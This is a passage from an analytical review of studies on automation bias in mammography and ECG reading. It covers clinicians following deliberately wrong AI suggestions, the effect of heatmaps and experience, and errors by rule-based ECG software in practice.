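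The researchers shifted 30% of the suggestions by one category without telling the readers. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, they wanted the errors to be plausible. With 60 altered cases and six readers, each AI round had 360 readings with a wrong suggestion. The suggestion appeared before the radiologist had made a judgment in half of these readings and afterwards in the other half.

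| | AI alone | AI with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice first: reader followed the wrong suggestion** | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| **Advice second: reader changed a correct judgment** | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

In the round without heatmaps, the timing of the advice made almost no difference. This is surprising, because forming an opinion first is an obvious way to avoid anchoring on the software's answer. The researchers suggest an initial unaided reading as part of a safer procedure, but their results give it little support. Cabitza (2023) even found that showing the AI's advice first was associated with higher diagnostic accuracy than asking for the human's judgment first.

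The two rates measure slightly different things. When the advice came first, some readers who chose the wrong category would probably have chosen it anyway, since neighbouring categories are easy to confuse. The rate for advice given second counts only readings in which the reader abandoned a correct judgment after seeing the advice. Those 61 readings are the clearest evidence of deference in either experiment, because they show what the reader had decided beforehand. The true rate may be higher than 33.9%, because the 180 readings may include some in which the reader's first judgment was already wrong, leaving no correct judgment to abandon.

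Pesapane and colleagues call this second pattern "anchoring-related revision bias". The name is a little confusing, because readers anchored to their own first opinion would have kept it. In about a third of these readings, they gave up their first opinion for the software's.

### Whether heatmaps halved the errors

The heatmaps in the third round came from Grad-CAM, a technique that colours the parts of an image that most influenced an algorithm's output. In principle, a reader can use a heatmap to check whether a suspicious category is based on a real abnormality or on harmless tissue. Both error rates fell by about half in this round.

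The researchers' statistical models, which also allowed for other differences between the readings, suggest a smaller improvement than the raw counts do. In the models, the heatmaps multiplied the odds of following wrong advice by an estimated 0.56 when the advice came first, and the odds of abandoning a correct judgment by 0.61, compared with 0.38 and 0.41 in the raw counts. Applied to the rates without heatmaps, the adjusted figures imply that both rates fell to roughly 24%, a reduction of about a third.

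Even that may overstate the effect of the heatmaps, because they always came last. By the third round, the radiologists had seen every mammogram twice and had spent a whole round with an AI that was wrong at least 30% of the time. A month may be long enough to forget a particular film, but a radiologist could easily remember that the suggestions were often off by one category. Growing scepticism would have reduced both kinds of error even without the heatmaps.

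The readers seem to have kept using the AI to some extent. On the cases with unaltered suggestions, their accuracy rose from 86.2% unaided to 90.1% with the AI and heatmaps, though practice with the same films could have produced some of that increase. The fixed order could also account for a good part of the fall in errors. The study cannot show how much, because it had no comparison group that read twice with the AI and never saw heatmaps.

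The heatmaps may also have been unusually helpful because the researchers altered the category after the algorithm had produced it. Unless they altered the heatmap too, it still reflected the original analysis. A reader might have seen a strongly coloured area beside a category that was too reassuring and become suspicious. When a working AI makes a mistake, its category and heatmap come from the same faulty analysis and are more likely to agree.

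In the 2023 experiment, readers misgraded most of the cases with wrong suggestions even though the interface also displayed a heatmap. But the heatmap could not have shown how an algorithm arrived at the wrong categories, because the researchers had made those categories up.

### Why residents changed their assessments

Cîrlig and colleagues studied readers' low rates of agreement with experts and also asked readers why they changed their minds. Ten residents at a Romanian hospital, with 3 to 12 months of experience in breast imaging, read 112 examinations covering 223 breasts. They gave each breast a BI-RADS category and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Four weeks later, they saw the same images again with their own earlier answers and the output of a commercial AI product. The product rated the level of suspicion as none, low, medium or high and marked the areas concerned, but did not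 suggest a BI-RADS category.

The residents changed the category in 216 of the 2,230 readings (9.7%) and changed only their confidence in another 325 (14.6%). Each time, they had to choose one of three reasons.

| Reason given | Changed the category | Changed only their confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **AI highlighted an overlooked finding** | 36.6% | 5.5% |
| **Trust in AI over initial judgment** | 32.4% | 83.4% |
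| **Other or unclear** | 31.0% | 11.1% |

Residents who noticed something they had overlooked were using the AI as detection software is meant to be used. But for 70 category changes, or about 3% of all readings, they reported deferring to the AI because they trusted it more than themselves. This percentage may be low partly because the AI had no findings in about two-thirds of the readings and most of the residents' first categories were already 1 or 2.

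The 83.4% is harder to interpret because the list had no option for "the AI agreed with me", the most natural reason to keep a category and feel surer of it. Residents who had that reason may have chosen "trust in AI" as the closest answer. Even so, an AI's agreement should make a resident more confident only to the extent that the AI is reliable.

Confidence rose in 372 readings and fell in 57, while exact agreement with the experts rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Agreement improved more where a decision about biopsy was at stake. Of the readings that the experts graded 4 or 5, the residents put 72.0% into one of those categories before seeing the AI's output and 82.3% afterwards. All these comparisons used the opinion of two experts as the standard, so the study does not show whether the residents found more cancers.

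Most of the changes moved toward the AI's output. When the AI reported no findings, the residents lowered 67 categories and raised 12. When it reported high suspicion, they raised 63 and lowered 3. Overall, 131 changes brought the residents closer to the experts and 80 took them further away.

Cîrlig and colleagues acknowledge that those 80 changes do not measure automation bias, because the study did not test deliberately wrong suggestions. The residents also did not reread the images without the AI, so rereading alone might have produced some of the changes.

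### How far experience protects

The residents were most easily influenced when they were unsure. They changed the category in 27.0% of readings where their initial confidence was 2 out of 5, compared with 3.6% where it was 5. AuntMinnie reports that the inexperienced readers in the 2023 experiment were also less confident in their own ratings than the other two groups. Experience may therefore protect radiologists mainly by leaving them with fewer cases where they are unsure enough to follow the software. If so, it would help them little on the cases they still find ambiguous.

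The protection from experience also seems to build up slowly. When the suggestions were wrong, the moderately experienced readers in the study by Dratsch and colleagues were only five percentage points more accurate than the inexperienced ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The very experienced readers were 21 points more accurate than the moderately experienced ones. There were only five very experienced readers, but their scores were close enough together that chance is unlikely to explain this gap. It could still reflect greater skill at unaided reading.

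Pesapane and colleagues found a smaller difference. When the advice came first, the two least experienced radiologists followed 25 of 60 wrong suggestions (41.7%), and the two most experienced followed 18 of 60 (30.0%). A difference of seven readings is too small to show an effect of experience, especially with only two people in each group. With heatmaps, the difference was even smaller, with the least experienced pair following 20.0% of wrong suggestions and the most experienced about 17%.

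Another simulation suggests that residents can become somewhat less susceptible to wrong advice as they train. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), residents received estimates of cancer risk that were either correct or deliberately wrong. They chose the correct next step in the patient's care in 84.0% of assessments with correct estimates and 67.3% with wrong ones. The accuracy of early-stage residents fell significantly when the estimate was wrong, but advanced residents' accuracy remained stable.

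Advanced residents' performance held steady there, which is odd because radiologists with 15 years' experience did much worse with wrong suggestions in the 2023 experiment. The form of the advice may partly explain the difference. A reader has to translate a risk estimate into a category, and may notice the conflict with the image while doing so, but can copy a suggested category directly. Testing this would require giving the same readers both kinds of advice.

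Experience is at best a partial safeguard against wrong advice. In the Italian study, the most experienced pair abandoned a correct judgment in 28.3% of the readings where wrong advice followed their own assessment, compared with 38.3% for the least experienced pair. If those rates held in practice, replacing the least experienced readers with the most experienced would prevent only about a quarter of these errors.

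## Experiments with wrong computer readings of electrocardiograms

The computer statement on an ECG names the condition, so it leaves the clinician even less to work out than a suggested BI-RADS category does. The main experiments with wrong statements avoid the chief weakness of the 2023 mammography experiment because each included readings of the same tracings without the software, which let the researchers subtract the errors that doctors would have made anyway. All found that wrong statements influenced junior doctors, but the size of the effect depends on whether one counts correct findings, agreement with the software or treatment choices.

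### Residents with and without the computer statement

In 2001, Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti tested 30 internal medicine residents on 23 ECGs in a laboratory, and published the results as *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error* (2003). Cardiologists had determined the findings on each ECG. Internists marked the residents' answers without knowing whether a resident had seen the computer's reading.

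In this randomised crossover experiment, each resident read with the statements in one period and without them in the other. The researchers matched the residents in pairs and assigned the two orders at random, so any benefit from practice should have been about the same with and without the software. The eye-tracking study of mammogram readers did not balance the effect of practice in this way, because everyone in it read unaided first.

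| | Without the statement | With the statement | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All findings: correct** | 48.9% | 55.4% | <0.0001 |
| **Statement right: correct** | 53.1% | 68.1% | <0.0001 |
| **Statement wrong: correct** | 56.7% | 48.3% | 0.131 |
| **Statement wrong: resident gave the software's answer** | 34.6% | 67.7% | <0.0001 |

Overall, the computer statements helped. Correct statements raised accuracy by 15 percentage points, but the residents still got almost a third of those findings wrong, even with the right answer printed on the page. Wrong statements lowered accuracy by 8.4 points, though this could be due to chance.

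The last row is much stronger evidence that the residents were deferring to the software. They gave its wrong answer about twice as often when they had seen it. But they also gave that answer 34.6% of the time when they had not seen it, because doctors make some of the same mistakes on their own. So about half of their agreement with the wrong answers would have happened anyway.

The residents gave the software's wrong answer 33 percentage points more often when they could see its statements, but their accuracy fell by only 8 points. In that condition, the share of correct findings and the share of wrong answers copied from the software add up to 116%, so they cannot be shares of the same set of answers. A tracing often has several findings, and some residents probably named the true one and added the software's false one. A score that counts only the true findings would not reflect that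 error, even though a false "heart attack" could lead to treatment.

When the residents could not see the statements, their accuracy was 48.9% for all findings, 53.1% for findings where the statement was right, and 56.7% for findings where it was wrong. Because the overall figure is lower than both of the others, the total must include findings on which the statement was neither right nor wrong, presumably because it did not mention them. These findings would be equivalent to cancers that the computer does not mark on a mammogram.

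### One proposal, wrong half the time

*The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017), by Novotny, Bond and colleagues, reports a larger experiment at a university hospital in Brno, in the Czech Republic. Thirty junior doctors read 100 ECGs three times, with four weeks between rounds. Half were cardiology fellows, and the others were fellows in specialties such as oncology and gastroenterology. All worked shifts in the emergency department, and on average they were in their third year of training after medical school. Eleven of the ECGs were normal and 23 showed life-threatening conditions.

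The researchers removed the original computer statements and wrote their own. The fellows read the tracings in one round without a proposed diagnosis and in another with one proposal for each tracing, half of which were deliberately wrong. They could confirm the proposal or dismiss it and write their own diagnosis. Half of the fellows did the unaided round first. In the final round, everyone chose from four proposals, one of which was correct.

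| | Cardiology fellows | Other fellows |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreed with a correct proposal** | 89.6% | 87.5% |
| **Agreed with a wrong proposal** | 30.7% | 42.3% |

Like the residents' 67.7%, the fellows' rates of agreement with wrong proposals overstate the harm, because some fellows would have made the same mistake unaided. Novotny and colleagues present accuracy in each condition as a chart, but it can be roughly estimated from their statistical model. The odds of a correct reading (correct readings divided by incorrect ones) were 1.40 times as high with no proposal as with a wrong one, 4.43 times as high with four proposals and 10.87 times as high with a correct proposal.

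Fellows who confirmed a correct proposal were right by definition, so accuracy with correct proposals was about 89%, or odds of 7.7 to 1. The other odds follow from that:

- one wrong proposal: 7.7 / 10.87 = 0.71 to 1, or about 42% correct
- no proposal: 0.71 × 1.40 = 1.0 to 1, or about 50% correct
- four proposals: 0.71 × 4.43 = 3.1 to 1, or about 76% correct

These percentages are approximate because the model also adjusts for specialty, experience and confidence. They also assume that the tracings with wrong proposals were about as difficult as the others. A wrong proposal lowered accuracy by an estimated eight percentage points, or roughly 5 to 12 given the uncertainty in the odds ratio. The 2003 experiment found a similar drop of 8.4 points, but its sample was too small to rule out chance.

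Although only about half of the proposals were correct, the fellows' accuracy averaged about 65% with them, compared with 50% unaided. Correct proposals gave them diagnoses they might not have thought of, and wrong ones often did little extra harm because the fellows rejected them or would have misread the tracing anyway. The high accuracy with four proposals is harder to interpret, because the right answer was always on the list and this round always came last.

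The setup could have made the fellows more or less deferential to the computer than they would be at work. Confirming a proposal took less effort than writing a diagnosis, which favoured agreement, but anyone who noticed that half of the proposals were wrong had good reason to distrust them. The fellows also had no information about the patients, so they could not check whether a proposed diagnosis of heart attack matched the symptoms.

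### Specialty and experience

The cardiology fellows read more accurately than the others in every condition except the one with correct proposals, in which the groups did not differ significantly. Correct proposals therefore brought the less skilled readers up to the fellows' level, which is a large part of the appeal of printing a diagnosis on the tracing.

It is less clear whether cardiology training protects against wrong proposals. Non-cardiology fellows agreed with them almost 12 percentage points more often than cardiology fellows did, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Some of it may also reflect weaker ECG reading rather than more deference to the computer, since less skilled readers are more likely to reach the wrong diagnosis by themselves.

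Bond, Novotny and colleagues (2018), in *Automation bias in medicine*, used what appear to be the same 9,000 readings but drew the firmer conclusion that automation bias affects less expert physicians more. They reported that when the computer's proposal was wrong, accuracy "dropped by" 43.20% among cardiology fellows and 58.95% among the others.

These drops are far larger than eight points, and the abstract does not give their baseline. The baseline can hardly be unaided accuracy. If the fellows were right about half the time unaided, their accuracy could not fall by 59 percentage points. A proportional fall of 43% to 59% would leave them right on only 21% to 28% of the tracings. Their odds of being right would then be at least two and a half times as high without a proposal as with a wrong one, but the reported ratio is 1.40.

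The drops make more sense as comparisons with correct proposals. If so, they combine the harm from wrong advice with the loss of good advice, as the 60-point gap among inexperienced mammogram readers did. They still suggest that the non-cardiology fellows' results depended more on whether the proposal was right. Novotny and colleagues also compared the fellows' performance with their own unaided readings and found that proposals changed the non-cardiology fellows' performance more.

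Experience made little difference among the fellows. Each extra month multiplied the odds of a correct reading by 1.01, which raises them by about 13% over a year. But the fellows were all at a similar career stage, and the researchers said they did not have the resources to run the experiment with senior doctors.

*Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, an analysis of 159,630 ECGs from ordinary practice, found that physicians with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7% of the automated reports. Those with 16 to 23 years' experience changed 41.5%, and those with more than 36 years changed 28.4%. These figures are hard to interpret as a measure of deference, because a physician who leaves a report alone may agree with it, and a change may introduce an error. They do suggest that willingness to edit the software's reports does not keep rising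 throughout a career.

### Confidence as a warning sign

A doctor who feels unsure about an ECG can ask a colleague, which might catch some of the errors that wrong computer statements cause. This works only if doctors are less confident when they are wrong. The Brno fellows rated their confidence in every reading from 1 to 10, and two cardiologists graded the readings as correct, almost correct, incorrect or dangerously incorrect. The table shows the correlation between confidence and grade, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

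| | Cardiology fellows | Other fellows |
|---|---|---|
| **No proposal** | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| **One correct proposal** | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| **One wrong proposal** | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| **Four proposals** | 0.23 | 0.18 |

(The abstract gives the correlation as about 2, which is impossible and evidently a misprint for 0.2.)

Fellows' confidence was only weakly linked to their accuracy when the software proposed no diagnosis, and the link was weaker when it proposed a wrong one. Fellows therefore could not rely on feeling unsure to recognize when the software had misled them. Bond and colleagues tried to predict whether a reading was correct from the fellow's confidence, age, experience and specialty. Their best model was right about 65% of the time, only slightly better than always guessing the most common result.

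The cardiology fellows were more confident than the others, both when they were right and when they were dangerously wrong. In one of the researchers' examples of a dangerous error, the tracing shows both a heart attack and a right bundle branch block, a delay in the electrical signal to one side of the heart. A fellow who reports only the block misses the heart attack, and the patient may go without urgent treatment. If the fellow reports it confidently, colleagues have little reason to look at the tracing again.

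Wrong proposals also lowered the confidence of fellows who rejected them. When cardiology fellows read a tracing correctly, their average confidence was 8.40 if the proposal had been correct and 7.76 if it had been wrong. For the other fellows, the averages were 7.47 and 7.05. The accuracy figures do not reflect this difference because all of these readings were correct. In a hospital, a doctor who is less sure of a correct diagnosis might order an unnecessary test or wait for a second opinion. The experiment could not measure such effects because the fellows only had to name a diagnosis.

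### The same reading but a different treatment

Southern and Arnsten, in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009), tested 105 internal and emergency medicine residents during teaching conferences. The residents heard a short case presentation, interpreted one ECG and chose how to manage the patient. Each took a handout from a concealed stack. Some handouts had a false computer statement reporting acute ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, and the others had none.

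The patient had chest pain. According to Little White Coats' *Article review* (2010), a physician's blog post about the study, the false statement mentioned ST elevation, the sign of a STEMI. The patient actually had pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart, and a catheter examination of the coronary arteries was normal. The mistake was plausible because pericarditis can also raise the ST segment.

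| | No statement | False statement | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recommended revascularisation, all residents** | 10% | 30% | 0.01 |
| **Recommended revascularisation, residents who read the ECG as ischaemia** | 25% | 54% | 0.048 |

The false statement had no significant effect on how the residents interpreted the ECG (p = 0.62). But it tripled the share who recommended revascularisation (a procedure to reopen or bypass a blocked coronary artery), which the patient did not need.

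If Southern and Arnsten had scored only the interpretations, they would have concluded that the statement was harmless. The same written interpretation can cover different degrees of certainty. Suppose a resident thinks there is a 60% chance that the ECG shows ischaemia, but would recommend an invasive procedure only at 75%. If the computer statement raises the estimate to 80%, the resident still writes "ischaemia" but now recommends the procedure. The Romanian radiology residents showed the first half of this process when they kept their BI-RADS category but became more confident after seeing the AI's output.

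The second row of the table fits this explanation, because residents who had called the ECG ischaemic were about twice as likely to recommend revascularisation if the computer had also called it ischaemic. This is weaker evidence than the first row, since it includes fewer residents and only just reaches statistical significance.

Greater certainty among these residents may not account for the whole increase. Without the statement, 10% of all residents and 25% of those who saw ischaemia recommended revascularisation, so at most about 40% of the group can have seen ischaemia. If the share was the same among residents with the false statement, those who saw ischaemia would account for at most 22 of the 30 percentage points. The rest would have to come from residents who recommended revascularisation without reading the ECG as diagnostic of ischaemia. They may have trusted the computer over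 their own reading, or decided that ignoring a printed warning was too risky. The calculation is only suggestive, because the false statement could have raised the share who saw ischaemia by too little for a study of this size to detect.

This result makes the other two experiments less reassuring. Both found that accuracy fell by only about eight points, but neither measured treatment. A wrong statement could have made doctors surer of a misreading they would have made anyway, without changing their scores. In practice, such a doctor might treat a patient whom a more hesitant colleague would have observed.

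### What a single ECG cannot establish

The study tested 105 residents on only one ECG. Testing more residents would have shown more precisely how much the computer's statement affected readings of this ECG, but would have revealed nothing about other ECGs. Pericarditis that resembles a heart attack is difficult to diagnose, and the patient's chest pain made the computer's diagnosis more believable. The same diagnosis might have had no effect if the ECG had been obviously normal or the patient had not had chest pain.

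The single case also tested only for commission errors, in this case recommending revascularisation because of a false statement. The study did not test for omission errors, which could be more dangerous, by including a tracing with "normal ECG" printed over a real heart attack. It also had no group given a correct statement, so its results cannot be used to weigh the harm of false alarms against the benefit of true ones.

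The experiment also had smaller weaknesses. The residents took handouts from a stack, which is not formal randomisation, although they could not see which version they were picking. They were also making decisions about a patient described on paper. In a hospital, a cardiologist would normally have to agree before anyone performed the procedure, and might have recognised the pericarditis. The 20-point increase is therefore in what residents recommended, and unnecessary procedures would probably increase by less.

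The Brno study used many tracings without patients, and the 2009 study used only one tracing, from one patient. A new experiment could combine their strengths by giving doctors many short cases, each with an ECG, and randomly assigning correct, wrong or no computer statements. It would record the diagnosis, the doctor's confidence and the treatment. The results would show whether the tripling in the 2009 study was typical or peculiar to a hard case.

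### Few recent experiments with wrong advice

A brief search of PubMed, preprints and the web found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which clinicians read ECGs with deliberately wrong AI advice. Such experiments may exist, but recent reviewers also rely on other evidence. Sánchez takes the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias from mammography. *Will You Tell Them When They Are Wrong?*, a 2025 commentary in a cardiology journal, illustrates the problem with a 2004 study of automated ECG reports.

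Researchers have tested wrong advice from newer AI on other medical tasks. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which physicians could consult a language model's recommendations while making diagnoses. Some received recommendations with errors and others received error-free ones. The trial has the same limitation as the 2023 mammography experiment, because it compares wrong advice with correct advice. It also tests reasoning about written information rather than reading a tracing, so its results would not transfer directly to ECGs.

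The closest recent ECG experiment used only correct advice. In *Tell Me or Show Me?*, Grundgeiger, Dering and colleagues (2025) asked 23 physicians at a German hospital to diagnose nine ECGs. Three came with a written diagnosis, three had the relevant segments marked and three had no support. The researchers told the physicians that the support came from a very good but imperfect algorithm, although it was always right.

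| | No support | Segments marked | Written diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diagnostic accuracy** | 56% | 66% | 80% |
| **Share of viewing time spent on the relevant segments** | 31% | 50% | 32% |

The written diagnosis improved accuracy significantly, whereas the smaller gain from the marked segments could be due to chance. But even when given the full answer, the physicians scored only 80%. Grundgeiger and colleagues suggest that some physicians did not accept the diagnosis because they could not find the signs on the tracing that supported it. If so, checking the advice led these physicians to reject correct answers. Checking would protect them from a wrong diagnosis only if they could tell whether a sign was absent or they had overlooked it.

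The marks made the physicians look at the relevant segments for longer, but the time they spent on those segments did not correlate with accuracy. Looking at the abnormality was not enough to diagnose it correctly, as with the radiologists who missed lung nodules they had looked at. Many physicians found the marks distracting and hard to ignore, and some felt biased towards the marked segments. Others liked the marks because they could still reach their own diagnosis, but 14 of the 23 preferred the written diagnosis.

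These results are preliminary because the experiment had so few physicians and only three ECGs in each condition. The researchers called for tests with less reliable support. A wrong mark and a wrong diagnosis could well have different effects. Marks over the wrong segments would draw attention away from the abnormality but leave the physician to name the condition. Judging by the viewing times here, a wrong diagnosis would hardly change the physician's gaze, but it would supply a wrong answer to accept or reject.

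## Misread electrocardiograms in everyday care

Researchers chose which computer statements would be wrong in the experiments, but in everyday care the software makes the mistakes itself, many of them on ECGs that doctors also find difficult. Its advice is therefore least reliable on some of the ECGs where a doctor would particularly want help.

### How the software reaches a statement

Many hospitals and clinics still use ECG software that applies rules written by people. One example is Marquette 12SL, which dates from 1980. According to GE Healthcare's *Marquette™ 12SL™ ECG Analysis Program Physician’s Guide* (2019), it takes a ten-second recording from all twelve leads, removes noise, finds and measures the waves, and applies its rules.

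Breathing and movement make the baseline drift, mains electricity adds interference at 50 or 60 Hz, and muscles add a faster jitter. Filters remove much of this noise, but Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz (2026), in *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, warn that a drifting baseline can look like the shifted ST segment of a heart attack. Some programs, such as the one in *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Wearable 12-Lead Electrocardiographic Platform*, do not interpret recordings that are too noisy.

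Next, the software finds the heartbeats. The QRS complex, the tall spike that appears when the main pumping chambers are activated, is the easiest part to detect because the voltage changes fastest there. *Potential of Rule-Based Methods and Deep Learning Architectures for ECG Diagnostics* describes a program that detects these spikes by their steepness, calculates the heart rate from them and averages the beats into one typical beat. The program leaves out beats that do not fit, because they may be noise or isolated abnormal beats.

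The software then marks where each wave begins and ends. The P wave, a small bump before the spike, comes from the atria, the heart's upper chambers. The T wave comes after the spike, as the main chambers recover. The software uses these marks to measure the intervals and heights for its rules. In an example from *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare*, the software measures the PR interval, which runs from the start of the P wave to the start of the spike. If this interval is longer than 200 milliseconds, the machine prints "first degree heart block".

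A mistake at an early step carries through to the diagnosis. If the software mistakes noise for a P wave, it will measure the wrong interval, apply the rule correctly and print the wrong condition. Outsiders often cannot tell which step failed, because manufacturers keep many of the detailed rules secret. A Japanese task force complains about this secrecy in *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram* (Katoh, Yashima and colleagues, 2021).

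### Where the steps fail

A patient's movement can produce waves that look as if they come from the heart. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) reproduces a tracing on which a patient's moving left leg caused ripples that the software labelled atrial flutter, a fast, regular rhythm in the atria. A careful reader could have spotted the mistake because the ripples were absent from lead I, which measures the voltage between the two arms and does not involve the left leg.

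P waves cause more trouble because they are small, sometimes flat, and hard even for experts to find. The software has to check for them to recognise atrial fibrillation, in which the atria quiver instead of beating, the P waves disappear and the heartbeat becomes irregular. A few extra beats also make the rhythm irregular, so if the software overlooks the P waves, it may print "atrial fibrillation" for a patient who does not have it. It can also mistake the ripples of fibrillation for P waves and miss the condition. Katoh and colleagues collected 272 consecutive wrong diagnoses from a cardiology clinic, and 51 of them were missed cases of atrial fibrillation.

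McLaren (2022), in an article for emergency physicians, cites a study in which the software correctly identified 95% of normal rhythms but only 53.5% of abnormal ones.

A pacemaker makes the heart beat by sending it small electrical pulses, which appear as thin spikes on the tracing. If the software misses the spikes, it applies the rules for natural heartbeats. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* (Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues, 2025) shows the ECG of an 85-year-old man with a pacemaker. The software labelled it as atrial flutter with a right bundle branch block. These mistakes are common enough to show up in hospital records. In *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, the term "electronic ventricular pacemaker" appeared in 446 automated reports before physicians reviewed them and in 2,036 reports afterwards.

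Software can also be wrong about a heart attack even when it measures the tracing perfectly and applies the diagnostic rule correctly. The rule for a STEMI requires the ST segment to rise by a set amount, but the segment is also raised in some healthy young people, and an artery can be blocked without raising it that far.

Manufacturers can loosen the software's diagnostic rules to catch more heart attacks, but this also produces more false alarms. Katoh and colleagues think manufacturers may sometimes do this. In one of their examples, the software diagnosed "acute myocardial infarction" from the ECG of a healthy 37-year-old man at an employment check-up. They also reviewed 50,000 consecutive ECGs from medical check-ups and judged the automated diagnosis inappropriate in 1,108 (2.2%). False diagnoses of heart attack, old or new, were the largest group, at 29.3% of the errors.

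### False atrial fibrillation in Swedish primary care

Lindow and colleagues studied how wrong computer diagnoses of atrial fibrillation or flutter affected treatment. They collected the ECGs of all adults whom the software had labelled with either condition at 31 Swedish health centres in the first half of 2016. Two experienced readers reassessed the tracings, and a specialist in heart rhythm checked those where the software seemed wrong. The researchers then searched the patients' records to see how their doctors had responded to the diagnosis.

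Both conditions can cause strokes, so doctors often prescribe anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots but make serious bleeding more likely. A patient given these drugs because of a false diagnosis takes on the risk of bleeding without the benefit.

| | Patients |
|---|---|
| **Labelled with atrial fibrillation or flutter** | 988 |
| **Label wrong** | 89 |
| **Label wrong and doctor's reading on record** | 77 |
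| **Doctor accepted the wrong label** | 36 |
| **Started an anticoagulant because of it** | 12 |
| **Of those 12, diagnosis later corrected** | 5 |

The label was wrong for 62 of the 908 patients labelled with atrial fibrillation (7%) and 27 of the 80 labelled with flutter (34%). In about half of the errors, extra beats had made the rhythm irregular, but 12 of the 27 patients wrongly labelled with flutter had an ordinary, regular rhythm.

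Doctors accepted the wrong label in 47% of the cases where their own reading was recorded. They consulted a cardiologist about nine ECGs, and the cardiologist corrected all nine. If those nine are among the 41 corrected cases, the primary care doctors corrected only 32 of the other 68 on their own. They presumably had doubts about the nine they referred, so sending every ECG to a cardiologist might not work quite as well.

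Only 3% of the misdiagnosed patients had come in with palpitations, and about half were at a routine appointment for a condition such as high blood pressure or diabetes. For many of them, the computer's printed diagnosis was probably the main reason to suspect a rhythm disorder.

The wrong diagnoses also led to referrals. Ten patients went to an emergency department, and one whose heart rhythm was already normal was referred for cardioversion, a procedure to restore normal rhythm.

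None of the 12 patients on anticoagulants had a major bleed, but this is weak evidence that the errors were harmless. Lindow and colleagues put the typical rate at 2.9 to 4.3 major bleeds per 100 patients a year. Even if all 12 had taken the drugs for a full year, one would expect only about 0.3 to 0.5 major bleeds. The seven patients with no recorded correction may have stayed on the drugs much longer, because later doctors tend to keep an earlier diagnosis.

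The 47% does not measure automation bias directly, because the study had no unaided readings to show how many of these tracings the doctors would have misread anyway. It also included only patients whom the software had labelled, so it provides no data on those whose atrial fibrillation the software missed.

### The same error in hospitals

Bogun, Anh and colleagues had earlier studied false diagnoses of atrial fibrillation in a hospital, in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (2004). Lindow and colleagues report that 19% of the computer's diagnoses of atrial fibrillation or flutter in that study were wrong, about twice the Swedish rate. But the physicians who ordered the ECGs left only 24% of the errors uncorrected, about half the Swedish rate.

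Lindow and colleagues also report that misdiagnosis changed the treatment of 42% of the patients, but they do not make clear which patients they mean. They probably mean those with uncorrected errors, because elsewhere they describe inappropriate treatment in the earlier studies as uncommon. If so, the error changed the care of about 10% of all wrongly labelled patients (24% × 42%). In Sweden, 12 of 89 (13%) received an anticoagulant they did not need. The risk per wrong label would then be similar in the two studies, even though the hospital physicians caught more of the errors.

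A later hospital study by Bae and colleagues found an error rate of 9% and a correction rate of 85%. Hospital doctors may be better at reading ECGs or have easier access to cardiologists, but the studies also used different software, whose mistakes may have been easier or harder to notice.

### When leaving a report alone is an error

*Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, from Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, is the largest recent study of how physicians handle computer interpretations. It covers 159,630 ECGs. Physicians changed 31.3% of the automated reports between 2011 and 2023.

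The least experienced physicians changed the fewest reports, about a quarter, but that does not show that they deferred more to the software. Suppose the software was right on 75 of every 100 ECGs they reviewed. They could have corrected all 25 errors and left the other reports alone, or rewritten 25 correct reports and accepted all 25 wrong ones. Both would give a modification rate of 25%. Accepting a report can be automation bias only if the report was wrong, and the Cedars-Sinai study, unlike the Swedish study, had no independent readings to show which reports were wrong.

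The study also counted any difference in wording as a modification, so rephrasing a correct diagnosis counted the same as removing a false diagnosis of heart attack. It left out physicians who changed more than 95% of their reports. Eight physicians supplied half of the ECGs, so their habits heavily influence the results.

The same uncertainty affects the trend over time. Physicians modified 42.2% of reports in 2011 and 2012, a peak of 47.6% in 2015 and 2016, and only 18.4% in 2023. The researchers suggest that better software may explain the drop, and newer versions of the program did have lower modification rates. But the rate could also have fallen because physicians became more willing to accept the software's readings, or because different physicians reviewed the reports.

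Physicians removed "anterior infarct" from 44.6% of the reports that contained it and "inferior infarct" from 32.0%, which fits the Japanese finding that the software diagnoses too many heart attacks. Overall, they deleted terms related to ischaemia 7,290 times and added them 869 times.

That imbalance could mean the software rarely misses ischaemia. It could also mean physicians are better at rejecting a printed finding than at noticing one the software left out, as the experiments on unmarked cancers suggest. Physicians did add missing pacemaker terms far more often than they removed false ones, but they may have known about a patient's pacemaker before they saw the ECG. Only an independent reading of the unmodified reports could distinguish between the two explanations.

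### An audit with a 39% error rate

Kraik and colleagues used independent readings to assess the software's errors, not the clinicians'. They recorded ECGs from 526 adults in Poland who reported various cardiovascular complaints. Specially trained medical students read the tracings first, and two cardiologists then checked them without seeing the automated interpretation.

They report that the software misinterpreted the ECGs of 208 of the 526 patients, or 39.5%. However, their breakdown by type of error covers only 193 ECGs (36.7%), and they do not explain the other 15. The 208 incorrect and 319 correct ECGs also add up to 527, one more than the number of patients. These discrepancies are small, and on either count the software got more than a third of the ECGs wrong.

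The figures for ischaemia are more misleading. The software missed ischaemia in 43 of the 193 misread ECGs (22.3%), but the discussion section states that it failed to diagnose over 22% of patients with ischaemia. The paper does not report how many patients had ischaemia, so the share that the software missed is unknown. The software also reported false ischaemia in 31 patients, which is 5.9% of all 526 patients. The discussion gives this as 16% of patients because it again divides by the 193 misread ECGs.

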